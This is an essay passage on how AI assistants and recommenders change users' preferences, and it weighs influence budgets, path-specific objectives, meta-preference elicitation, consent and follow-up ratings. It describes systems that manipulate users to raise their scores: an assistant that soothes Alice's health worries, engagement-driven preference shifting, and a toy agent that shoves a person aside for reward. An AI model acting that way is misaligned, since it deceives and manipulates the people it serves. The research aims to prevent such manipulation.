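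*Normative Economics and Paternalism* objects to the whole approach on the ground that values belong to persons rather than to momentary selves. If Alice is only a collection of momentary selves, there is no person whose autonomy the assistant could respect. This seems too strong, since people ordinarily weigh today against next year and remain one person. But the objection explains why doing well on average by Alice's various selves is not the same as having her permission.

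### Influence that people ask for

People often seek out influence on their preferences, though most of this discussion treats it as a danger. In Pettigrew's book, Giang values seriousness in everything and wishes he valued it a little less. His friend Gail has the balance he would like, and he expects that spending more time with her would shift his tastes toward hers. There seems to be nothing wrong with that. Students likewise take courses partly to acquire tastes they can't yet appreciate, and people go to therapists to change how they think.

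An assistant that refused to influence its users would serve some of them badly. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man named Charlie who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that serves his initial preferences encourages those patterns, even though Charlie would otherwise have come to question their value.

Such an assistant also could not avoid influencing preferences altogether. A menu has to list some dish first, and Pettigrew cites experiments in which people tended to favour whatever they encountered first. Family, friends and the media also help shape everyone's goals. Many liberal philosophers therefore require only, for autonomy, that people endorse their goals when they reflect on them and on how they arose.

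In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) argues that AI "choice engines" could help consumers overcome poor information and behavioural biases that harm their future selves, while leaving them free to choose. Sunstein also cites surveys in which strong majorities in the United States, Australia and several European countries endorsed nudges toward healthy lifestyles, although people may approve of a policy for everyone without asking to be nudged themselves.

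Advance commitments are the clearest case of influence that people invite. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and he tells the crew to ignore him if he begs for release. His authority over his later self is easy to accept because he expects the song to overpower his judgment. Alice's first request has the same form. If her desire for the burger is a craving she would disown an hour later, the case for holding her to that request is strong.

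Pettigrew's example of Fernando is harder to judge. Fernando's pension scheme lets him irrevocably pledge 10% of his future payments to effective charities. He wants to make the pledge now, but he knows that once he retires he will want the money to go to his children. The older Fernando will have different but respectable values, not impaired judgment. Making the pledge is therefore more like deciding what to do with somebody else's money than guarding against temptation.

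Alice's request could be of either kind, and she may not have known which when she made it. One way to find out is for the assistant to hold her new instruction for a day, since a craving would probably pass in that time but a considered change of mind would not. But the soothed Alice would still confirm her order the next morning, so a delay distinguishes a lapse from a settled preference without showing where the settled preference came from.

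Some philosophers would object even to a commitment that Alice made freely. They hold that autonomy also requires substantive independence, meaning that others must not control how a person forms her desires and plans, even with her voluntary consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that this requirement would reserve autonomy for ways of life that the theorist happens to approve of. Alice's arrangement is mild, because she can still order by phone when the assistant refuses to place the order.

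### Manipulation, power and practice in choosing

Every menu has some order, but that doesn't make every order acceptable. A canteen that lists salad first and an assistant that plays down a user's symptoms both influence people's choices, but the assistant also gives the user a false picture of their own situation. Franklin and colleagues cite one account on which influence is manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. On another account they cite, subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. By this second standard, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable ways to change preferences, but induced addiction is not.

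Pettigrew raises a different objection, which depends on who is doing the influencing. He accepts that the man nudged into parenthood may endorse his new goals on reflection, and that his autonomy, as many liberals understand it, may survive. He still objects to the nudge because it lets a government shape its citizens' ends, as party propaganda in schools would. He extends the point to any actor with very significant power over a person's life. Influence that would be harmless from a friend like Gail may therefore not be harmless from a company whose assistant talks to millions of people. Gail influences one or two people, who influence her in return and can stop seeing her. The company can apply the same gentle pressure to all its users, may profit from the result, and knows far more about them than they know about it.

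A less familiar cost is loss of practice. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill compared the mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. If the assistant turns down every burger on Alice's behalf, she never has to turn one down herself, and she may be worse at it when the service is unavailable. Franklin and colleagues' model of preference change makes this plausible, because it treats willpower and knowledge as capabilities that develop with practice. In the model, people also tend to prefer what they find easy, so losing a skill could itself change their tastes. However, the research behind the model concerns how skills grow with practice, not whether people lose the ability to choose when software chooses for them. Also, not all such practice is worth having, since Luke loses nothing important if he never gets better at remembering his pills.

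### Disclosed, reversible, invited and reasoned

An assistant that is open about changing its user's preferences gives her a chance to object. This matters under Christman's conditions because a person can hardly resist the development of a desire if she doesn't know anyone is cultivating it. Disclosure has to cover the method as well as the aim, since someone who agrees to WalkToJoy's walking messages has not agreed to its animal pictures. Even then, disclosure isn't sufficient, since a person may understand exactly what a system is doing and have no practical way to avoid it.

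If the user can undo a change, a mistake does less harm, and her continued acceptance is better evidence that she endorses the change. Gretchen could bring a burger from home. If the old cafeteria returned after some months of salad and she still chose salad, Elster's contrast suggests that her taste would be more than an adaptation. Lasting changes need stronger justification beforehand because the person may later be unable to judge them from her earlier point of view. But reversibility can't be an absolute requirement. Fernando's pledge would be pointless if he could cancel it, and a literacy course is acceptable even though its effects are hard to undo.

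An invitation matters a great deal, as the cases of Giang and Odysseus show, but it covers only the influence the person had in mind. Alice invited her assistant to refuse her orders, but not to make her ashamed of eating, though shame might have worked better. Her second request, for one fast-food meal, didn't invite the assistant to talk her out of worrying about her health. An assistant can also steer a user toward inviting a particular kind of influence, so an invitation she thought of herself should count for more than one she chose from a list of suggestions.

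Influence through reasons changes what a person wants by giving her something she can check. If the assistant tells Alice that her cholesterol has fallen, she can ask her doctor, and if the figure is wrong, she has grounds to change her mind back. If the assistant only soothes her, she has nothing to check. Yet influence that doesn't work through reasons isn't always disrespectful. The pictures on Ted's cigarettes work mostly through disgust, and a smoker who books a hypnotist is asking for a method that doesn't rely on argument. Both are respectful because the smokers have a standing wish to quit, and the pictures are also truthful about what smoking does. When the assistant soothed Alice, she had no standing wish to stop caring about her health, and the assistant had no evidence that her worries were unfounded.

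## Rules that limit influence and still allow help

Alice's assistant soothed her because doing so raised its score. A designer could rule out some ways of raising the score without redefining it, as Kanwal and Tran do. In their model, the system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, but it may use only policies that meet five constraints on how it changes the person. They call these constraints meta-preferences, although a designer writes them and the user may never have thought about them. They present the five as one possible set.

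### Coherent, endorsed, informed and free to change

The inner coherence rule limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. For example, someone may work longer hours to support his family and end up neglecting them. The system estimates how far these layers of preference favour different actions, adds up the disagreement over time and keeps the total below a set limit. But it could reduce a conflict by changing either of the preferences involved. Alice, who craved burgers but worried about her health, becomes more coherent if her worry is soothed.

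Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be in hindsight with what happened. Kanwal and Tran measure this by the preferences the person holds at the end of the period, so Bob, by then a conspiracy theorist, would approve of having become one. They also mention requiring endorsement over a window of time, which would help Bob only if the window included moments before the system changed him.

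Epistemic integrity prohibits a system from doing anything expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences. It doesn't cover moral disagreement. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences. The constraint would stop an assistant from telling Alice that fast food is harmless. It might not stop the walking app from truthfully reporting that the sofa would have been more enjoyable tonight, even though such reports push the user toward the worse routine.

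Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of a person's options open when it is less sure what she wants. If a user stops answering, the app can't tell whether she is bored or has sprained her ankle, so it might send fewer suggestions but keep her walking plan. Kanwal and Tran count the freedom to change one's beliefs and preferences among the options to keep open, but they don't write the constraint as a formula.

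### An influence budget for the walking app

None of those four constraints directly limits how far a system may move someone. Bounded influence does. Let θ<sub>t</sub> be the person's preferences at time t, π the system's policy and π<sub>0</sub> the baseline policy. The distance between the preferences expected under the two policies is

Δ<sub>t</sub> = d(E[θ<sub>t</sub> | π], E[θ<sub>t</sub> | π<sub>0</sub>]),

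where d is whatever measure of distance suits the way the designer represents preferences. The rule sets a limit at each step and a budget for the whole period:

Δ<sub>t</sub> ≤ δ<sub>max</sub> for every t, and Δ<sub>0</sub> + Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + Δ<sub>T</sub> ≤ B.

In the four-week example, the distance is the gap between the user's acceptance rate and her 40% baseline. It starts at zero, and an app with a budget of 30 percentage points has used all of it by the end of the third week.

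| After week | Acceptance rate | Distance from baseline | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 50% | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 55% | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 60% | 20 | 50 |

Stopping at that point may not be enough. If her new taste lasts, she will be 15 points above the baseline after week four, which brings the total to 45 even though the app sent nothing that week. To stay within 30 points over four weeks, the app would have to stop after the first week, for a total of 20, or shift her taste only slightly more in the second. Stopping after two weeks would bring the total to 5 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 35.

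The budget therefore measures both the size of a change and how long it lasts, which seems reasonable because a lasting change in someone's tastes matters more than a passing one. But over a long enough period, even a tiny permanent change will exceed any fixed budget, so the budget is hard to interpret unless the designer also states the period.

As written, Kanwal and Tran's limit at each step controls how far the user moves from the starting point, although they describe it as a way to control the speed of change. With δ<sub>max</sub> set at 10, the app could move the user 10 points in a single week, but it could not move the user 5 points a week for more than two weeks. A designer who cares about speed would limit how much the distance grows from one week to the next. A weekly limit of 5 would allow the gradual climb but not the 10-point jump.

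The formula also averages preferences before comparing them. If the same suggestions were equally likely to raise the user's rate from 40% to 60% or lower it to 20%, the average would still be 40%, so the formula would measure no influence. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would reveal the effect.

### What the budget leaves out

Two users might both move from 40% to 60%. One had hoped to become a keen walker and did so after a few good walks. The other came to like walking because of animal pictures whose purpose nobody had explained to her. Each change uses 50 points of the budget, so the budget limits wanted learning as much as manipulation.

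New information can use up just as much of the budget. In principle, learning that the park is ten minutes away changes a user's beliefs, not her preferences. But where a system can't observe preferences, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing how people would act in a fixed situation under each policy. A user who knows how close the park is will act differently, so telling her would count against the budget.

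The total also depends on a baseline that nobody observes. If better weather caused half of the user's climb, every distance halves and the month's total is 25 points instead of 50. The app would then be within its budget, even though the log is the same.

A randomized comparison can provide an average baseline, as in the chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, which tracked the gap between groups over 20 daily sessions. But if a walking app based its penalty for influence on an average gap, the penalty would be too large for users whom the suggestions hardly affected and too small for those they affected most.

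Someone also has to decide what the baseline should be. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. A budget would then restrict the help that person needs most. Still, a budget permits some influence that one of a person's possible selves would object to, whereas unambiguous desirability gives every possible self a veto.

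### Two proposals from 2022

Earlier researchers had tried to build similar limits into recommender systems. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and their colleagues proposed penalizing a recommender for the shifts it causes in users' preferences. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how preferences would develop under an unreleased recommender. They then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes they have some reason to trust. They use two rough versions of safe shifts, one in which preferences stay as they were at the start and another in which they develop as they would under random recommendations.

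If x<sub>t</sub> is the item a user picks and u<sub>t</sub> her preferences at the time, both written as lists of numbers, her engagement is the product u<sub>t</sub> · x<sub>t</sub>. The penalized recommender maximizes the expected total of

u<sub>t</sub> · x<sub>t</sub> + ν<sub>1</sub>(u<sub>0</sub> · x<sub>t</sub>) + ν<sub>2</sub>(u<sub>t</sub><sup>random</sup> · x<sub>t</sub>).

The recommender earns a high score only for items that would also have appealed to the user as she was at the start and as she would have become with random recommendations. The weights ν<sub>1</sub> and ν<sub>2</sub> set how much these two comparisons count.

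The team tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly. They gave the recommender an incentive to shift preferences by making users more predictable, and so easier to engage, if their preferences moved to certain places. The table shows average totals over ten steps for a recommender that planned ahead, with all three terms weighted equally.

| Engagement judged by | Without penalty | With penalty |
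|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, users ended up enjoying items they would not have cared about at all before. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced current engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept. It also worked when the recommender was trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users, raising the sum from 3.36 to 15.52.

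The penalized recommender was trained to maximize this sum, so its higher result is less impressive than it looks. More usefully, the simulation showed that an imperfect model of users was good enough to steer the recommender away from large shifts. It provides little evidence about whether the safe shifts should be trusted. Random recommendations also moved the simulated users, toward the side opposite the one the ordinary recommender favoured. Carroll and colleagues caution that real preferences are more complex and that their method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

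*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) goes further. Given a user's initial preferences and a sufficiently varied supply of content, its algorithm finds a mix that leaves those preferences approximately unchanged. In the paper's model, the total shortfall in performance grows only with the logarithm of time, so the average shortfall per recommendation shrinks toward zero. But the paper measures performance against the initial preferences, so the shortfall doesn't include any loss to a user who wanted to develop new tastes.

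*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove an agent's incentive to control "delicate" parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. The main example is a user's preferences. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The method cuts this chain by calculating the reward as if the delicate part had followed its default course, whatever the agent does.

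In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it sees nothing to gain from barging and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. (It has no reason to fish them out, either.)

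In the walking app, the method removes the part of the reward that comes from changing the user. With a horizon of four weeks, that lowers the value of the first ten suggestions from five and a half walks to four. But four walks are still better than none, so the app may send the same suggestions, and her rate will still climb to 60%. The method would make a difference if the app had to choose between plain messages and messages with animal pictures. If both led to the same number of walks today, the app would get no extra reward for sending the pictures.

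A larger simulation had the same limitation. Users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Compared with ordinary training, path-specific objectives slowed this drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only where preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. Tastes that people construct when asked seem less promising. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method needs, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions. They must also decide which parts of a person's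 life count as delicate, which is a moral choice.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later gave the idea a firmer basis. It proves that, under its definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through the outcome to its reward. Cutting that path therefore rules out intentional influence in this sense, but the agent can still influence the outcome as a side effect. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues grouped both earlier proposals under natural shifts reward, the objective under which an assistant would still push Derek into poetry.

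### Asking which changes are welcome

Ashton and Franklin (2022) object in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that neither proposal considers whether the user welcomes the change. A causal model can show that the app made someone like walking more, but not whether she minds. Ashton and Franklin want systems to learn that from the user.

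Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself. A system can't tell from either attitude what to do, because a person with a guilty pleasure may have no wish to lose it. Ashton and Franklin therefore distinguish what people think of their present preferences from what they want to prefer in future. A system would also have to ask which methods of change a person would accept, since someone who hopes to love walking by next year might still refuse the animal pictures.

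Some evidence suggests that systems can learn such wishes and that acting on them helps. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one recommender on each set of answers. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 new participants, the two recommenders made different suggestions to 2,504 people. Of these, 52% chose to read the article matched to their actual preferences, compared with 40% for the article matched to their ideals. But after reading, people felt better off with the article matched to their ideals (3.91 versus 3.20 on a seven-point scale), even though they enjoyed it less.

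This is good evidence that clicks miss something people care about. It doesn't show that following people's ideals changes their preferences for the better, because each participant read only one recommended article. Personal finance tips also sound more worthwhile than a paternity scandal, which may have led some participants to say they felt better off.

What people say they want in general can also be a poor guide to their particular choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said mattered in an AI's responses with how they rated 29,347 responses. Features the survey didn't ask about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly linked to ratings as textual signs of the qualities it did ask about. Likewise, a user who says she wants "encouragement" may have said little about which messages she would welcome.

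Asking about meta-preferences leads to a regress, because the question can itself change what people want. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires. But he also describes a lawyer who becomes frustrated with her career only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Thinking about the question leads her to want to be a painter. The desire may well be her own, but she might not have had it if nobody had asked.

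An app that asks "Would you like to become someone who enjoys walking?" could likewise produce the wish it records. It could then ask whether the user is happy to have formed wishes that way, but that question may influence her too. Franklin and colleagues note that people can have third-order preferences, such as a desire for their ethical preferences to be consistent, but these can also be influenced. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could target the meta-preferences first and then change the ordinary preferences with apparent permission.

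They think meta-preferences are generally more stable. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. If they are right, each further level of preferences may be harder to influence, and a designer could reasonably stop after one or two. They leave open how easily a system could change meta-preferences. Until that is known, designers could fix the wording and timing of questions about meta-preferences instead of letting the learning system choose them. The questions would still have some influence, but the system could not search for the version that gets the most yeses.

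Asking users for their reasons would also help. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured changes in people's choices over several days but could not determine what caused them, and it recommends asking users for more than choices. If a user says "I found a nicer route," the app has reason to treat her new answer differently from one she can't explain.

### Consent, renewal, control and reversal

Procedures can protect people even when the system's estimate of their wishes is wrong. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences could ask for consent before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content but not its effect on them. Such consent protects the preferences a person has before the change.

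It works only if the system can predict the change and describe it fairly. Asking before each of 40 walking suggestions would also burden the user. The app could instead ask once about each method and use the answers to set the influence budget. A user might allow up to 20 points of change through information about routes and none through animal pictures. The budget would then distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, provided the app could work out which method caused each change.

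Permission also goes out of date. *PRISM-X* (2026) shows a simple way to renew it. About 22 months after participants had described in their own words how an AI should behave, researchers showed them their descriptions, asked whether they still agreed and invited them to edit the text. Of 530 people, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that their description still represented their preferences. That is encouraging, but people may agree more easily when shown their own words, and their tastes in particular replies can change even if they still agree with a general description.

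Renewal protects a person from being held to something she no longer wants. It does little for someone like Bob after he has changed, because he would gladly renew. Permission would be safer if it expired unless the person extended it, so that doing nothing ended the influence.

User control lets people correct a system without waiting for it to ask. In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026), most participants wanted an AI learning aid to adapt to them automatically but also wanted to control how it did so. One group designed a setting for prior experience, and another participant proposed that the aid keep information from earlier tasks only with the user's consent. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) offers sliders, each with a definition, for the values that a feed promotes or demotes. It notes that what people want to see may differ from the values they hold,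 so a slider set from a personality survey could misrepresent them.

Many people find it hard to say what they want in enough detail for such controls to work. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe an ideal feed, then randomly assigned each person to either an interview with a language model or written instructions for improving the description on their own. After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% preferred their first one. With written instructions, preferences were split almost evenly. The interviewer helped by suggesting directions and raising cases people had overlooked, but this could also have given them new preferences. Control is therefore better protection if users can see and edit the resulting description. Brown similarly argues for recommenders that explain their suggestions, because people may otherwise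 draw false conclusions about themselves from what they are shown.

Easy reversal protects people who consented by mistake or could not have known how a change would feel. The app can easily show the user what it has inferred about her and let her reject and delete it at once. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a system that concludes from someone's viewing that he likes 1970s musicals. If he says he doesn't, the system can treat that viewing as an anomaly. Leaving should also be as quick as joining. Franklin and colleagues describe audits that find and remove "sludge", which includes needless steps that make it harder for people to do what is good for them.

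But deleting the app's estimate does not restore the user's earlier taste. If she regrets having come to like walking or dislike quiet evenings at home, switching off the suggestions may not change her back. When the app can't undo an effect, limiting the speed of change gives some of the same protection. A user who moves 5 points in the first week can notice and object before she has moved 20.

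## Choosing what to ask and when to ask again

Consent, renewal and correction all require the system to ask the user questions, which take her time and patience. The system has to ask some questions to avoid guessing, but if it asks about everything, she will soon answer carelessly or not at all. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how often the answer will be useful, how long it will stay true and how much trouble it is to give.

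### The value of an answer that expires

Suppose a question costs the user 1 unit of effort, and the answer saves her 0.4 units on each later task while the preference holds. The preference holds at the first of these tasks and survives from each task to the next with probability s. Over a long series of tasks, the expected saving is

0.4 × (1 + s + s<sup>2</sup> + …) = 0.4 / (1 − s).

The system should ask if s is 0.8, because the saving is 2.0 units, but not if s is 0.5, because the saving is only 0.8. The number of tasks also matters. With s at 0.8, three tasks would save 0.98 units, slightly too little to justify asking, but a fourth would bring the total to 1.18, which is enough.

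This calculation assumes that an outdated answer does no harm. Suppose instead that the system can't tell when the preference has changed, and that using an outdated answer leaves the user 0.1 units worse off on each task. The system should then stop using the answer once the chance that the preference still holds falls below 20%.

| Chance of surviving to the next task | Saving if outdated answers are harmless | Saving if each outdated use costs 0.1 | Tasks before dropping the answer |
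|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 2.47 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.28 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 3 |

At 0.8, the question is still worth asking. If the system can repeat the question, the best interval is six tasks rather than eight, because a fresh answer is worth more than the last uses of an old one. But if an outdated answer lost 0.4 units per task, as much as a current answer saves, the total saving would fall to 0.76 and the system shouldn't ask.

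Asking may also harm the user by changing her preference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the question shifts what she wants in a way she would object to, and that such a shift would leave her 5 units worse off. This reduces the expected gain from asking by 0.5 units. If s is 0.8 and outdated answers are harmless, the question still gains 0.5 units, but if the chance of a shift were 20%, it would gain nothing. The risk is probably small for one neutral question, since a single questionnaire changes average behaviour very little. Leading questions, or the same question every day, could be worse.

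Without this penalty, the formula could favour questions that influence the user's preferences. Suppose that asking "So you're a morning person?" made a passing preference last longer, raising its survival rate s from 0.5 to 0.8. The saving would rise from 0.8 to 2.0, and the system would ask the question because it prolonged the preference. A designer could avoid this by calculating the saving with the survival rate the preference would have had without the question.

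### Questions that pay off over many tasks

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to web agents, which book, shop and schedule for a user online. In its example, asking a traveller which seat she prefers carries a penalty of 0.15 and improves each later seat choice by 0.05. Asking therefore loses 0.10 on any single flight, so an agent that considers only the current task never asks, however often she flies. Over four flights, the improvements total 0.20, which is more than the penalty.

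If the preference had only a 0.8 chance of lasting from one flight to the next, the total gain over the four flights would be 0.148, slightly less than the cost. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can become outdated, but they don't discount their estimate for this.

Their agent calculates how much knowing each unknown preference would improve choices on sample tasks. It weights the results by how often it expects such tasks to come up, then subtracts the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing personal information. They tested it on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes and a series of tasks such as booking flights, choosing restaurants and arranging meetings. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the unknown preferences worth asking about were like the seat preference, in that no single task justified the question. An agent that valued questions by their benefit to the current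 task acquired 5.1% of these preferences, while the new agent acquired 80.3%.

Acquiring more preferences was not always better. An idealized planner that knew the answers and future tasks in advance acquired 44.9% of them, yet gained more from them. After subtracting the penalty for asking, the total results over ten tasks also differed less than the percentages did.

| Approach | Questions per user | Net benefit |
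|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Value questions by the current task | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| Value questions by future tasks | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Ask what a language model considers most worth knowing | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Idealized planner | 2.1 | 7.06 |

The new agent's advantage over an agent that valued questions by the current task was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06). The advantage was larger, and significant, over 20 tasks among the 120 users who had at least one preference like the seat example. The evidence against asking too much is much clearer, since asking everything was worse than asking nothing. The language model that ranked questions by importance learned every attribute that had no effect on any task, such as a favourite colour.

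The idealized planner never needed to ask about a preference like seat choice before the first task that used it. An agent could therefore wait until the user books a flight, provided that it then considers later flights too when deciding whether to ask. If preferences change over time, waiting also means the answer is more recent when the agent first uses it.

### Signs that an answer is out of date

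To use the formula, a designer needs to know roughly how long preferences last. *HorizonBench*, first released in April 2026 and revised that November, includes data from 160 people who completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events in the main analysis, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of two points, the figure was 45.7%.

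The survival rate therefore depends heavily on how large a change must be to count. These figures also partly reflect ordinary inconsistency in people's answers, and they may not apply to other users because most of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

The benchmark tests whether language models detect a change in preference that a user never states. One of its simulated users enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks. Given six months of conversation, a model must choose which of five replies suits her now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

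The best of 25 models answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. When they were wrong, all 25 chose the outdated reply more often than chance, but it made up only 29.2% of errors on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. The models were also only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from something other than preference change, partly because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

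A smaller test gives a better reason to ask again. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered 200 questions using only the relevant conversations, and got 27% and 58% right, respectively. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. A system could prompt the user to state the change by asking at the right time.

Searching old conversations is a poor substitute for asking, because people who mention a diagnosis or a new job rarely say which of their preferences it will change. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the relevant event less often than random selection did (18.5% against 22.1%). When a user shares such news, an assistant could instead ask whether they want anything done differently, and make it easy to answer "no change".

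### Learning from reactions instead

A system can avoid some questions by learning from how people react to its suggestions. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, from February 2026, a small language model learns general patterns from simulated people and then adapts to its user on her device. She can accept, reject or ignore each suggestion, and rate its timing, style and respect for her control. The model then adjusts its internal activations without retraining.

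In simulation, the assistant's decisions about whether to speak up matched the user's wishes 14% of the time before training, 82% after general training and 88% after individual adaptation. But GPT-4.1 had both generated the training data and played the users. When Llama-3.1-70B or Claude Sonnet 4 played them, the match rate fell to 40% and 55%, respectively. The scores may therefore depend as much on the simulated users as on the assistant.

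Thirty people also compared pairs of responses to everyday situations and chose the personalized one 62% of the time. But the situations came from the lives of fictional personas whose preferences the participants didn't know, so the result suggests that the responses were better in general rather than better suited to the people judging them. The same participants were then split into three groups of ten, and each person had ten interactions with an assistant. Those with an adapting assistant gave higher average ratings for satisfaction, trust and comfort than those with a fixed one. This is encouraging, but the estimates are imprecise with so few people.

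Coco, a desktop assistant from November 2026, monitors the user's screen and uses her next actions to learn when to offer help. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a week-long test with ten people. Coco's timing score, which falls with both unwanted offers and missed opportunities to help, rose from 0.199 to 0.515 out of 1.

Shao and colleagues warn that an assistant that learns only from responses to its own offers may learn to make fewer offers and so have less to learn from. Their assistant, Coco, therefore looks back for moments when the user repeated steps or got stuck, and treats them as missed opportunities. Shao and colleagues concede that these moments suggest possible needs rather than confirmed preferences. A user may repeat a step because she wants to learn it. Coco can ask fewer questions only because it observes the user continuously, so its designers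 prefer to keep the raw screen data on her own machine.

### What people think two days later

Users usually rate a conversation before they know how things turned out. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that developers should ask again after people have acted on an answer, checked it or seen the consequences. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts users for a rating after a chatbot conversation on a topic such as travel or shopping. If a related email such as a booking confirmation arrives later, BITE shows the conversation again and prompts users to say whether they would now rate it differently.

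Eight people used BITE for two weeks. Of 182 recorded conversations, 71 received both ratings, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in eight. Of the five measures, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence because testing five measures raises the chance of a false positive.

The interviews show more clearly what a delay can add. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. An immediate rating could not have reflected what the participant learned later.

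But the assistant may have influenced the later judgment too, as it did with Alice, and the follow-up questions may also have influenced it. One BITE participant said the repeated surveys made her more conscious of how affirming the chatbot was, and she became more critical of it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias.

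A system should therefore not simply replace the earlier rating with the later one. It could keep both, with their dates and the user's reason for the change. Other people can check a reason such as the repealed policy, and users would be more likely to give such reasons if the system first asked what had happened and then asked for a new rating. A developer could also measure the effect of the follow-up itself by randomizing which conversations get one.

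The direction of the change is also evidence about its cause. An assistant that was winning people over would tend to raise later ratings, but most changes in the BITE study were downward. The chatbot's influence is therefore a less likely explanation there, although the surveys may have made people rate more strictly.

### Adapting the way a system asks

In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied software that builds an interface for a user's task and embeds questions in it as prompts. Some prompts appear as small marks beside a chart or list, while others offer alternative layouts or show a rough sketch before the finished version. Twelve people each used the software for three tasks, and together they acted on 139 of the 330 prompts.

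Participants said that 63% of the preferences they rated had not been on their minds until they saw the prompt. When they expressed a preference through a prompt, they chose one of the displayed options 79% of the time. The software therefore helped form preferences as well as record them, and its options limited what people were likely to ask for.

People acted on 24% of prompts when they first appeared, but on only 13% to 15% when the software showed them again. Yet they rated the prompts they ignored and the prompts they used as almost equally welcome (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5). Some had looked at an alternative and decided they preferred what they had. The assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* can therefore be wrong when it treats an ignored suggestion as a sign that it has misjudged the user.

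Kim and colleagues suggest adapting prompts to the person more than to the task. In their data, differences between people accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome prompts felt, and differences between tasks for 4%. But with only 36 sessions, grouping them by 12 people would account for about 31% of the variation by chance alone, and grouping them by three tasks would account for about 6%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

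Three of the participants returned for a three-day deployment and completed six or seven sessions each. From the fourth session, the software used a profile of how each person liked to be asked. Several parts of the profiles had settled by the second session, and all three people broadly recognized themselves in the results. They wanted sliders to adjust the profile, and preferred one profile for all tasks to a separate one for each task. But their own history was little better than pooled data at predicting whether they would act on a prompt, and for one person it was slightly worse.

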